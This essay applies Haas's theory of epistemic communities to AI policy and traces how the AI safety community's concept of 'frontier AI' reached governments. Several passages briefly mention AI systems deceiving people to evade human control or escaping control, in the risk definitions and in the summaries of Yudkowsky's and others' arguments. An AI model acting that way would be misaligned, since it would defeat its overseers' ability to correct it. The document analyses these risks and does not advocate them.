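# How expert communities shape the concepts governments adopt for regulating new technologies

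## Why governments borrow concepts from experts

Governments that set out to regulate an unfamiliar technology often take their key words, definitions and numerical limits from specialists. In 1992 Peter Haas, an American political scientist, wrote the standard account of networks of such specialists, which he called "epistemic communities". Scholars have since used the idea to explain agreements on nuclear weapons and the ozone layer. The regulation of advanced AI offers newer cases. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023), a paper led from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, defined a class of "frontier AI" models. Two months later, the British government announced a Frontier AI Taskforce with almost the same definition.

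A rule must define what it applies to. A transport ministry that wants to protect people from fast, heavy machines on the road needs a name for the machines, such as "motor vehicle". It also needs a boundary, because electric bicycles and mobility scooters have wheels and motors too, and a measurement that an inspector can carry out. European Union law on the approval of two- and three-wheeled motor vehicles excludes bicycles whose motor only assists the pedals, has a continuous rated power of no more than 250 watts and cuts out before the bicycle reaches 25 kilometres an hour. Watts and cut-out speeds are engineers' quantities, and legislators who want to use them depend on engineers to know which ones are relevant to danger.

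When lawmakers define a technology vaguely, the people who carry out the law have to guess what it covers. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) describes city employees who did not count automated licence-plate readers or software that compares booking photographs as AI, though both depend on machine recognition of images, so a city rule on "AI" could easily have missed both.

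New technologies make legal terms harder to choose, because officials must do so before anyone fully understands what the technology will do. By the time its effects are plain, industry and users have built around it and the rules are difficult to change. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* applies it to the vocabulary of AI law, where a badly chosen term can become fixed in statute. So officials look for people who already know the technology. The companies that build it know the most, but they also have the most to gain from a convenient definition. *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), the UK government taskforce's first progress report, gave this conflict of interest as the reason for having a neutral third party develop tests of AI models, since companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". Researchers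 outside the companies seem the natural alternative, though in AI the two groups overlap a good deal.

Governments also borrow concepts because they are short of time. The British government published a general white paper on AI regulation in March 2023, announced its taskforce in April and hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Officials on that schedule had good reason to adopt existing vocabulary.

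### Words, definitions, framings, thresholds and proxies

Borrowing can be shallow or deep, depending on what officials take over.

A term such as "vehicle" or "frontier AI" does very little by itself to settle what it covers. The Institute for Law & AI collected 101 definitions for 69 terms that writers have used for advanced AI, and noted that people often use "foundation model", "generative AI" and "frontier AI" interchangeably.

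A statutory definition can make a word narrower or broader than it is in everyday use. EU approval law, for example, narrows "motor vehicle" by excluding bicycles with weak pedal-assist motors. Definitions also determine how far a law reaches and what the agency enforcing it may do. If a legislature adopts an expert's term without defining it, courts in many countries will give the term its ordinary meaning, which may differ from what the experts meant.

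A framing is a way of describing a problem that makes some causes and remedies more prominent than others. Describing the electric bicycle as a replacement for the car suggests subsidies, while describing it as an unlicensed motorcycle suggests number plates. A definition that looks neutral can also carry a framing. Krafft and colleagues surveyed AI researchers twice, with 98 usable responses in one survey and 86 in the other, and compared the answers with definitions in published policy documents. The researchers favoured definitions based on technical function, while the policy documents more often used comparisons with human thinking and behaviour. Krafft and colleagues argue that the human comparison suits hypothetical future systems better than the tools already in use, and so may draw policy towards the future at the expense of present harms. They did not measure what any government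 went on to do. Their policy definitions also include one from the IEEE, an engineers' association, so not all the "policy-makers" in the study are officials.

A threshold is a point on a scale at which legal treatment changes. For the bicycle motor, it is 250 watts. New York's law on frontier AI sets it at 10^26 computing operations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

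A proxy is something measurable that stands in for what the regulator cares about but cannot measure directly. For example, no instrument measures how dangerous an electric bicycle is to pedestrians, so the rule uses motor power and cut-out speed.

Most thresholds measure a proxy, and it is easy to blame the number when the proxy is at fault. A legislature can lower a 250-watt limit on motor power to 200 watts if it is too generous, but no limit will help if motor power has little to do with injuries. American export controls on computers had this problem in the 1990s. Officials first set the threshold for a "high-performance computer" at 195 million theoretical operations per second, and they had to update it six times within a decade as chips improved. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the controls still became less and less effective at keeping computing power from US adversaries.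 The institute calls this "governance misspecification", meaning that the thing named in the law no longer matches the law's purpose.

### Who the experts are and how their work reaches officials

In AI, governments get these concepts mostly from policy researchers, who work at institutes, universities, companies and advocacy bodies and write proposals meant for governments. *Frontier AI Regulation* has 24 authors with 22 affiliations between them, including a Washington think tank (the Center for a New American Security), Harvard, the University of Toronto, a law firm, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind train the kind of model that the paper proposes to regulate. According to a note on the first page, authorship does not imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by any author's employer.

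Publishing a paper is the most visible way for experts to reach officials, and governments publish some of these papers themselves. The Government Office for Science (2023), which advises British ministers, prepared a paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI with contributions from more than 50 experts. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* later credited reports of this kind with laying the groundwork for an international agreement on assessing the science of AI safety. Because the government was praising its own departments, this is weak evidence of influence, but it does show a route by which outside expertise can reach a diplomatic text.

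Researchers also go to work for governments, either as permanent hires or on secondment, where their employer lends them for a fixed period. In September 2023 a minister told the UK Parliament, in *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), that the taskforce had made the Oxford researcher Yarin Gal its research director and would work with another researcher from Cambridge. Researchers move to AI companies and funders as well as to government. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's frontier AI law into practice, lists the jobs its contributors have taken since. One joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under that law. One went to the AI company Anthropic, two went to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and an adviser to the project went to OpenAI.

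Advisory groups give experts a formal role in policymaking. The British taskforce's external board had seven members, including Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit. The board also included the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and the deputy national security adviser. California's governor asked a group of academics and policy experts for a report on frontier AI policy, which appeared in 2025. Singer and colleagues trace the approach of the state's law to that report. Under this approach, companies design and publish their own safety practices, and public bodies check the claims. One of the co-authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had co-led the group that wrote the report, so this is partly an insider's account of the group's influence.

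Consultations are open to anyone, and the March 2023 white paper drew responses from over 400 people and organisations. In its comments on the white paper, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, urged the government to lay the groundwork for regulating frontier models. Jess Whittlestone, who worked there, was one of the six lead authors on *Frontier AI Regulation*.

Some outside organisations help write the law itself. In California an organisation can sponsor a bill, which usually means working on the text with the legislator's staff. Two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, were among the sponsors of the state's frontier AI law. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by technology companies weakened the Californian text, and *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* (Andrews)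 describes similar pressure in New York. New York's final version demanded less of developers than the bill the legislature had passed and dropped a test based on training cost, but it kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. An expert measure can evidently survive a negotiation that removes some of the obligations attached to it.

### Foundation models and training compute

Two technical terms recur in nearly all of these laws and proposals. The first, "foundation model", means an AI model that a developer trains on a very broad body of data and that people can then adapt to many different tasks. The term comes from Stanford University, and the UK government borrowed it directly: the glossary of its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) reproduces the Stanford definition with credit. A typical foundation model learns from an enormous quantity of text by predicting the next token,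 which is a word or part of a word. Models trained this way can answer questions, translate, summarise documents and write computer code, whereas a system that recommends videos does only one job.

These models have a wide range of uses, which is awkward for regulators, who mostly work sector by sector. A hospital, a bank and a school may all use software built on the same model, so a fault in the model appears in all three, under three different authorities. This is a reason to place some duties on the developer as well as on the businesses that use the model. The EU's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI" for much the same class of models. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately avoided that term because they meant a narrower group at the leading edge.

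Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. A model contains a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, a computer runs text through the model, compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next, and shifts the parameters slightly so as to reduce the error. For the usual design of language model, each token costs about two operations per parameter on the way through, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out the corrections. This gives a rule of thumb:

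training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of text takes about 10^26 operations, which engineers call FLOP, short for floating-point operations. Some recent designs use only part of the model for each token, and for these only the parameters in use are counted. The figure measures the amount of work, not the speed. A computer that performs a billion billion operations a second would need a little over three years to finish.

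Training compute is an attractive proxy for a model's capability because more compute has generally produced more capable models and developers can estimate the amount before training begins. Anderljung and colleagues proposed a very large amount of compute as a first way to identify models that might need regulation, and added that data and algorithm quality also matter.

### The official texts

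These are the main official texts on advanced AI, in order of date, with their standing in December 2026.

- US Executive Order 14110: President Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.
- Bletchley Declaration: 28 countries and the EU agreed it on 1 November 2023; it has no legal force.
- Seoul commitments: 16 AI companies made these voluntary safety pledges on 21 May 2024, at the second international summit.
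- EU AI Act: in force since 1 August 2024, with duties for general-purpose models applying since 2 August 2025.
- EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: published on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with those duties.
- California's SB 53: Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) records.
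- New York's RAISE Act: Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026; it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026).
- US Executive Order 14409: President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, creating a voluntary scheme for federal vetting of top models before release; the administration had still not published the details in October, as Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions*.
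- Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act: Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026; it takes effect on 1 January 2027, with many duties starting in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

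## What an epistemic community is

The laws and declarations on advanced AI share much of their vocabulary, and several people advised on more than one of them. One organised body of experts may have supplied the concepts, or officials in different countries may have read the same papers. Political scientists have a fairly exact definition of such a body of experts.

### Haas's definition

Haas (1992), in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field, whose knowledge gives them authority on policy questions in that field. Members can come from different disciplines, but they must have four things in common. Cholera is a useful example. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, recalls that scientists long disagreed about whether a microbe or foul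 vapours caused the disease. Once they settled on the microbe in the late 1890s, governments could agree on international sanitary rules for the first time.

- **Shared values** give members a reason to act. The cholera scientists thought that governments ought to prevent epidemic deaths.
- **Shared causal beliefs** explain what produces the problem and therefore which remedies should work. If a microbe spreads through dirty water, a city needs clean water. If vapours are to blame, it needs fresh air.
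- **Shared tests of validity** are the group's own standards for accepting a claim. A bacteriologist wanted to find the microbe in patients and grow it in a laboratory, and a bad smell in the affected district proved nothing.
- **A common policy enterprise** is a set of practices that members direct at the problem in the belief that people will be better off. Inspecting ships, reporting outbreaks and drafting sanitary rules would all count.

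Haas's criteria do not require an epistemic community to be right. He was interested in the influence of agreed knowledge, and he held that experts can agree on something false. Doctors who believed that foul vapours caused disease, for example, could have formed an epistemic community.

Haas suggested identifying a community's members by looking for names that recur on delegation lists and among the people who draft background reports. The researcher then reads their publications, speeches and testimony to see whether their beliefs match. If the experts use mathematical models, the researcher can check whether they rely on the same variables and equations.

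The idea is older than Haas's article. In 1935 the Polish physician Ludwik Fleck wrote about the "thought collective", a group with a common style of thinking. In 1962 the historian Thomas Kuhn described scientific communities whose members share a paradigm, a set of beliefs and methods that guides their research. According to Cross, the sociologist Burkart Holzner was the first to use the term "epistemic community", in 1968. He and John Marx later applied it to people who share a faith in scientific method. In 1975 John Ruggie used the term in his work on international politics for people whose roles grow up around a dominant way of seeing social reality.

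Haas narrowed the term to an identifiable, usually small group of people who agree on particular causal claims. He required this agreement because people who trust the same method can still interpret ambiguous data differently. Nearly all AI researchers would belong to a single community under Holzner and Marx's usage, but very few would under Haas's.

### From uncertainty to institutions

Haas's account of how such a group shapes policy has three stages, which he called uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalization.

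Uncertainty, in his sense, arises when officials can only partly estimate a problem's consequences, or when success depends on what other states decide. Officials then need more than missing facts. They need someone to explain a process, such as how a pollutant moves through the air and what will happen if nobody stops it. Habit can keep them from noticing this need until a crisis comes. A crisis also makes leaders unsure who their allies are and which policy would help them stay in office, so they can rely less than usual on power politics to guide them. Experts sometimes cause the crisis themselves, when newspapers report one of their findings.

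At the interpretation stage, experts explain causes and likely effects, point out links to other problems and help officials work out what their own country stands to gain or lose. Haas argued that expert advice can change a state's interests, which many theories of international relations assume the state already knows. For example, a government that sees a chemical only as a valuable export gains an interest in banning it when scientists show that it damages the country's own harvests, even though the country's power and wealth have not changed. Experts also rule out options that their causal account implies will fail. Politicians still choose, and some want advice to justify a decision they have already made and someone to blame if it goes wrong. Haas thought that even then, the advisers may move policy beyond what the politicians intended.

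Institutionalization begins when community members take posts in ministries, advisory bodies and international secretariats, or when officials delegate work to them. The community's ideas enter routine procedure and spread to other governments through officials who have accepted them. Cooperation can then continue after the balance of power that first supported it has shifted. Haas expected the community to keep its position until a later crisis cast doubt on its advice.

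British AI policy in 2023 fits this outline fairly well. Ministers were short of time and knowledge, researchers offered a definition, and the new taskforce recruited researchers. But the same events would have happened in the same order if ministers had chosen advisers who already agreed with them.

### Groups that look similar

Many groups try to influence policy, and most of them use experts. Haas distinguished epistemic communities from these other groups mainly by whether their members share both values and causal beliefs. The table extends his comparison to groups that other scholars have described.

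| Group | What holds it together | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Interest group, such as whaling companies | A material interest or a fixed agenda | Shared causal beliefs and tests of validity |
| Advocacy network, such as "Free Tibet" activists | A moral cause | Shared causal beliefs and tests of validity, for which it may turn to outside experts |
| Advocacy coalition: officials, lobbyists, researchers and others who work for the same policy over years | Common beliefs about the policy and coordinated action | Shared tests of validity |
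| Community of practice, such as people who do the same kind of work in the same way | Common ways of working | A policy enterprise, and often shared values |
| Bureaucracy, such as a transport ministry | Its mission, budget and chain of command | Shared values and causal beliefs |
| Profession, such as economists | Training and methods | Shared values and a policy enterprise |

An epistemic community can form inside a profession, as John Maynard Keynes's followers did within economics, and its members can hold government posts. Haas distinguished these members from ordinary bureaucrats by how they use their posts. Bureaucrats mostly protect their agency's mission and budget, whereas community members pursue a policy that follows from their beliefs about the problem.

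He also offered a test to separate experts from interest groups. If new evidence undermined their causal beliefs, experts would withdraw from the debate, while interest groups would carry on. The test is good in principle but hard to use, because evidence on a disputed policy is rarely clear enough to make anyone withdraw.

Of the related concepts, advocacy coalitions are the hardest to distinguish from epistemic communities, since an epistemic community can belong to one. In the handbook chapter *Epistemic Communities*, Dunlop (2011) notes that scholars who study such alliances usually use theories of coalitions and interests, and that the idea of an epistemic community has developed little as a result. Some scholars have similarly tried to treat epistemic communities as one kind of community of practice. Cross opposed this because people can share a practice without being aware of it, let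 alone having a policy goal.

### Cross's revision

Under Haas's definition, a group either is an epistemic community or is not. Cross argued that communities vary in strength and proposed that more internally cohesive ones persuade outsiders more easily. She measured cohesion by four signs of professionalism: selection and training, the frequency and quality of meetings, shared professional norms, and a common culture. None of these has a minimum score, so a community can be weak on one and still be strong overall.

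Her example is the European Union's Military Committee, made up of three-star generals and admirals who represent the member states. In interviews in 2009 they told her they had no trouble agreeing on joint advice, which she attributed to their similar training and careers. She also found that when capitals ordered senior officers to oppose a consensus, the officers often stayed away and sent a deputy to read out the instructions.

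Cross thought members could be diplomats, judges, bankers or clergy, not only scientists or outsiders, provided that they shared professional expertise and policy goals that followed from it. In her view, their authority comes from society's recognition of their expertise, even where nobody can test the knowledge behind it, as with nuclear strategists' theories of nuclear war. She also gave crises a smaller role than Haas did. She saw uncertainty as the normal state of international politics, so experts are always at work, and a crisis may make governments ask for more advice without making them more likely to follow it.

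Her revision makes the theory easier to apply to AI, where many of the relevant experts are lawyers, security analysts or officials, but it also makes it easier for a group to qualify as an epistemic community. Her evidence on the Military Committee comes largely from its own members, who have reason to describe their work as harmonious. Cohesion is not always a strength either, since people who train together and meet constantly may agree because the group includes nobody with a different perspective.

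### Objections and replies

David Toke and Ronald Krebs argued that scholars took experts' access to decision-makers for granted and neglected rivals who might be more convincing. Krebs accepted that leaders consult experts on technical matters, such as the effects of pollution, but doubted that they do so on the basic questions of foreign policy. Cross replied that many epistemic communities are inside government, where access is easy, and that governments sometimes create them, as when the European Commission convenes panels of "wise men".

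This reply accounts for the experts' access but implies that they are somewhat less independent. Dunlop describes communities that officials select to justify a decision they have already made. For example, European leaders who wanted a monetary union appointed the Delors Committee to work out how to create one. These experts can have a lot of influence over how a government does something but very little over whether it does it.

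Krebs also suspected that experts might be serving their own careers or their country's strategic interests. Haas gave counterexamples. Atmospheric scientists employed by a company held to their findings against its immediate economic interest. C. Everett Koop, the US Surgeon General, personally opposed abortion but resisted political pressure to condemn it on medical grounds. These cases show that professional standards can prevail, but not that they usually do. Dunlop cites a survey of nuclear scientists in the United States and the European Union, published in 2007, in which left-right values and national context affected their policy preferences. Haas also argued more generally that social pressures influence all specialists but do not push them all in the same direction. Researchers therefore have to check for bias case by case.

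James Sebenius, a specialist in negotiation, raised a different problem in the same journal issue as Haas's article. Experts who want results have to turn their "natural coalition" of believers into a "winning coalition" by bargaining with people who do not share their beliefs. If a measure passes because of a deal, the experts' knowledge should not get the credit. Dunlop largely agrees but argues that bargaining and persuasion can both occur, at different times. In her study of European policy on growth hormones, calculation best explained the early dealings between Commission officials and their experts, but the officials later came to share the experts' outlook. She also recommends judging experts by what officials learned from them, because their effect on the final policy is usually indirect.

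In a 2000 article, Dunlop criticized Haas for not saying which of his four features matters most. In a later chapter, she draws on Haas's own writing to argue that causal beliefs and tests of validity are the two essential ones, because without them a community has no agreed knowledge to offer. Cross considers professionalism the most important. Dunlop counted 638 publications in 54 disciplines that cite Haas's article, and found that scholars rarely check a group against all four features. More often they use "epistemic community" as a metaphor for any experts who give advice.

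### The AI safety community

Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues applied the term to AI in *Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety* (2023). They studied people who worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or end humanity. These people came together around three sets of ideas: effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good; longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future; and the study of threats to human survival.

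Ahmed and colleagues analysed four of the community's activities, according to the notice for a talk on the work at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Web forums and career advice draw people in and give them a shared picture of which problems matter. Forecasting produces estimates of how AI will develop. Research papers turn moral concerns into technical problems, and prize competitions offer money for work on them. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that the four activities reinforce one another, and that the resulting culture fuses members' moral convictions with their claims to knowledge. They also argued that the community is sure to keep its voice in the global debate because its members work across technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

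The study describes how a community sustains itself. It is much weaker evidence of influence, because knowing where people work does not show whose advice a government took. Later writers have been less careful about influence. *Contesting AI Safety*, a Tech Policy Press commentary that cites the study, describes this culture as driving much of today's research and policymaking.

Ahmed and colleagues also used a looser definition than Haas's. It requires only shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, so a group could qualify without agreeing on causes or policy. AI policy researchers include company staff, lawyers and security specialists as well as members of the safety community, so they need checking against Haas's full list of criteria.

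**Values.** The safety community's values are fairly clear. Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace them to effective altruism, which treats reducing threats to human survival as a long-term moral priority. The wider group's values are more mixed. A security analyst may care most about rival states, and a company lawyer about rules that a business can follow. *Frontier AI Regulation* has 24 authors, who did not commit themselves to every claim in it.

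**Causal beliefs.** Most AI policy researchers who write about frontier models accept that more training compute tends to produce more capable models, that some capabilities are dangerous, and that duties on developers can reduce the danger. Agreement weakens beyond these three claims. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) summarises a longer argument, in which more capable systems become better at pursuing long-term goals without supervision, and those goals are then likely to conflict with human flourishing. Even the founders of the field draw different conclusions from such arguments. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, expects either a very good or a catastrophic outcome, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and cause human extinction. Someone who accepts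 only the first three claims can support a duty to report large training runs, but someone who shares Yudkowsky's view will consider that duty far too weak.

**Tests of validity.** *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of keeping AI systems' goals and behaviour acceptable to people. Nine discussed their limitations properly, but none of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with such a small sample the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28 per cent. The papers are technical, but policy researchers depend on such work when they tell governments what models might do.

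AI safety researchers do check one another's work, but often outside the usual scientific channels. Transformer, a news outlet whose main funder also finances much of the field, reports in *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that many publish first on the web forum LessWrong. To join its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, authors have to earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. There are good reasons for this arrangement. Peer review in computer science is often poor, and even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in AI.

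Haas's definition lets members set their own shared standards, and the forums arguably have such standards. But it also requires recognised expertise, which outsiders have to grant, and standards that satisfy members may do little to convince them. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal who has urged colleagues to publish in mainstream venues, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment research as "very fringe".

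**Policy enterprise.** A shared programme is the easiest of the four to show. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out points on which AI researchers from around the world agree. These points concern what to study, though, and the conclusion acknowledges that better tools for managing risk do little by themselves to improve governance. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025), a workshop report by scholars of how people and AI systems affect one another, treats the safety community as a model to follow. It attributes the community's influence to structured tests with quantifiable results and to proposals that officials can add to existing rules. It cites the growing number of national AI safety institutes and the recurring summits as signs of success. This praise doesn't prove that the community caused those developments, but it suggests that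 outsiders see a joint programme.

The safety community would also score well on Cross's measures of cohesion. Transformer reports that MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, is nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Many researchers live in London or around San Francisco, and their colleagues are often also their friends or partners. Transformer presents these facts as reasons to fear groupthink, and quotes a 2025 paper's concern that a small, overlapping set of researchers may read too much into signs of "rogue" behaviour in AI systems. Cross's theory predicts that such a group will be persuasive, but not that its advice to officials will be good.

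### Researchers concerned with present harms

Other researchers, in a field usually called AI ethics, study harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Many of them have the same technical training as safety researchers and publish at the same conferences, but the two groups disagree about what goes wrong and why.

According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective, such as maximising clicks when the designers wanted well-informed readers. Ethics researchers look at the institutions and data around the system. A hiring tool that learns from past decisions will repeat the prejudices of the people who made them, however precisely the engineers state its objective. These diagnoses lead safety researchers to work on interpreting and controlling models, and ethics researchers to call for regulation, accountable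 institutions and a say for the people affected.

Ethics researchers argue that attention to speculative catastrophes takes money and talent away from people whom AI is harming now. Engineers reply that demands for "justice" or "inclusion" are often too general to build into a model.

Roytburg and Miller measured the divide by mapping who writes papers with whom. They used keyword lists and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from the proceedings of twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified each author by the mix of keywords in their papers and drew a network of the 4,564 who had written at least two, in which 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within one camp.

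Their other figures make the gap look smaller. Just over half of the researchers in the network fell into a mixed category because their work contained both vocabularies. Among pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9 per cent could reach each other through a chain of five or fewer co-authorships, against 21.5 per cent when the labels were shuffled at random, so the camps are somewhat further apart than chance would produce. The study leaves out preprints and forum posts, where safety researchers publish much of their work, and it covers scientific collaboration rather than advice to governments.

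Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety broadly, as all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Their definition covers bias and privacy as well as loss of control. They defend it on practical grounds, because the boundary of a field affects who counts as an expert in it, and therefore who gets invited when politicians discuss AI safety. *Whose Safety?*, a November 2026 paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, continues the argument over the term.

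### One community, two rivals or a coalition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's enlarged field would not be an epistemic community in Haas's sense, because its members would all aim to prevent harm but would not agree on what causes it. In that respect they would resemble a broad social movement, though with far more expertise.

The two AI camps also differ from the usual rivals because both can be right. A hiring tool can discriminate today and a future model can escape control, so evidence for one danger does not count against the other. Dunlop, by contrast, describes a clear case of rivalry from South Africa, where Jeremy Youde found an epistemic community and a "counter-epistemic community" with incompatible explanations of AIDS. The AI camps compete mainly for officials' attention and money, and better science alone cannot settle that competition.

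AI policy researchers as a whole are best described as a coalition. They often agree on a measure, such as duties for the developers of the largest models, but want it for different reasons. The smaller safety community at the centre comes close to meeting Haas's definition of an epistemic community. Its members share values, a programme and their own ways of judging claims. They agree less on how the worst outcomes would come about, and outside scientists do not fully accept their standards of proof.

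Haas's theory starts with officials who do not understand a problem. Their uncertainty can explain why they ask for advice, but not which experts they listen to when two qualified groups are available. Dunlop studied disputes over growth hormones and a hormone that raises milk yields. She found that experts in Europe and the United States interpreted the same evidence differently, and each side used its own experts to justify its policy.

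The choice of advisers also affects which harms a policy covers. Roytburg and Miller argue that the AI safety and AI ethics camps each give governments only part of the picture. They contrast the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which in their view largely neglects bias and fairness, with UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics, which do not address long-term catastrophe. Their criticism of the safety report is too strong, since it has a section on bias, but the two documents do differ in emphasis. An official who read only the safety report would form a different idea of what an AI law is for than one who read only UNESCO's recommendations.

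## What counts as adoption: the case of frontier AI

The AI safety community could meet all of Haas's criteria without having changed any government document. To find out whether its concepts reached governments, a researcher has to compare the experts' texts with later government texts, and then ask whether the first led to the second. "Frontier AI" is a good test case because the main texts are short and public, and all appeared within five months of one another in 2023.

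### Four levels of adoption

A government can adopt an expert concept at four levels. First, officials use the word, as when a minister promises to do something about "e-bikes". Second, they adopt a definition of what the word covers, such as a bicycle with a motor that assists the pedals. Third, they adopt a measure, which is a quantity an inspector can check and usually a numerical limit, such as 250 watts of motor power. Fourth, they attach a legal duty to whatever falls outside the limit, such as an obligation to insure it.

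A concept can reach any of these levels without reaching the next. Officials often pick up a word because everyone around them is using it, and never explain what they mean by it. A policy paper may define a term without giving a way to measure it, so nobody can be certain whether a given product fits the definition. Governments measure many things for years without requiring anything of the people who make them. They can also reach the later levels without using the word. The EU's AI Act places duties on the most capable general-purpose models, but it classes them as models "with systemic risk" rather than "frontier" models.

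According to the Institute for Law & AI, a definition in a statute can clarify what the legislature intended, and it can give particular people rights or obligations. A definition in a speech or summit declaration can only clarify intent. Claims that experts shaped policy tend to rest on a government's use of a term, which is the easiest level of adoption to observe and also the easiest for a government to take up or abandon.

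### Evidence that experts were the cause

Four kinds of evidence bear on whether experts caused an adoption. The simplest is timing, since the experts must have published the concept, or at least circulated it, before officials used it. Timing alone proves little, because a concept can precede a policy without influencing it.

Matching wording is stronger evidence of adoption, especially when the shared words are arbitrary. Two people describing the same technology will use some of the same words, but if they also share an unusual phrase, one has probably read the other.

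A known route means that a person or document carried the concept from the experts to the people who drafted the text, for example through a secondment, a meeting, a consultation response or a citation. The route must have existed before the drafting, which writers on influence sometimes don't check.

The last test is whether officials would have chosen differently without the experts. Good evidence would include an earlier draft that used another term, a record of a rejected alternative, or a similar government that had no contact with the experts and made a different choice. Governments seldom publish drafts, so researchers can rarely apply this test well. Without it, they cannot rule out that the experts only supplied the wording for a decision officials made for other reasons.

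Three rival explanations can produce much of the same evidence:

- **A common source.** Experts and officials may both have taken the concept from somewhere else, such as a company's publicity.
- **Justification.** Officials may have made their choice first and then looked for experts who supported it, as Dunlop describes.
- **General use.** The term may already have been current, so that both groups used it as anyone would.

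An expert paper and a government document may share a word because it was already in general use, but that is unlikely to explain a shared sentence. It is harder to rule out that an official sought out a convenient expert to justify a decision. The government document would still come later, use matching words and have a clear route from the expert's work, so only the last test can detect this.

### How "frontier AI" came to mean dangerous AI

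"Frontier" has described new technology since at least 1955. *Frontier AI* (2023), a post on the history of the term from the blog Making Science Public, cites an *Oxford English Dictionary* example from that year about guided missiles. The blogger searched news and academic databases for "frontier AI" and found the first clear uses in 2018, several of them in Chinese news sources. In March of that year *China Daily* reported that Wan Gang, China's science minister, wanted to train experts for "frontier AI-related science issues". A month later a computing magazine described China as a leader in frontier AI research such as deep learning. The academic database Scopus returned only nine articles, the earliest a 2019 piece by Chinese researchers on AI in medicine. Some of these writers discussed ethical problems, but they used "frontier AI" to mean the newest AI, and none made danger part of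 the meaning.

These databases miss what people said in company offices and online forums, where the phrase may have been more common. British officials were certainly using it by the summer of 2023. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, a press release of 7 June, used the term without defining it, mentioning the risks of "frontier systems" and describing OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic as "the three most advanced frontier AI labs". It also recorded that the prime minister had met the heads of all three companies in May.

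A month later, on 6 July, Anderljung and colleagues defined "frontier AI models" in *Frontier AI Regulation* as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples of such capabilities included helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

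"Frontier AI Regulation", published in July 2023, defined frontier models as those that "could" have dangerous capabilities. The word was deliberate, because several of the practices the paper proposed, such as assessing a model's risks before training it, have to begin before anyone knows what the model can do. The paper said that the models then on the market did not appear to have such capabilities, but that regulators would be prudent to assume the next generation might. The category therefore largely covered future models.

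Anderljung and colleagues also left out narrow models, which do one kind of task, even when these are dangerous. Researchers had set a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules, and it generated more than 40,000, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues argued that harm from such a system is intended or at least foreseeable, so more targeted laws suit it better. Foundation models, they argued, can develop dangerous abilities that nobody sought. They added that safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and that a model can spread quickly through theft or open release. They used these three causal claims to support proposals for safety standards, registration and reporting, and enforcement, possibly through licences.

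The paper therefore offered a good deal on how to define frontier AI and what duties to impose, but much less on how to measure which models qualify. Anderljung and colleagues could not say where the line for "sufficiently dangerous" should fall. They described their own definition as "lacking in sufficient precision to be used for regulatory purposes" and said it was not their role to settle exactly which models the rules should cover.

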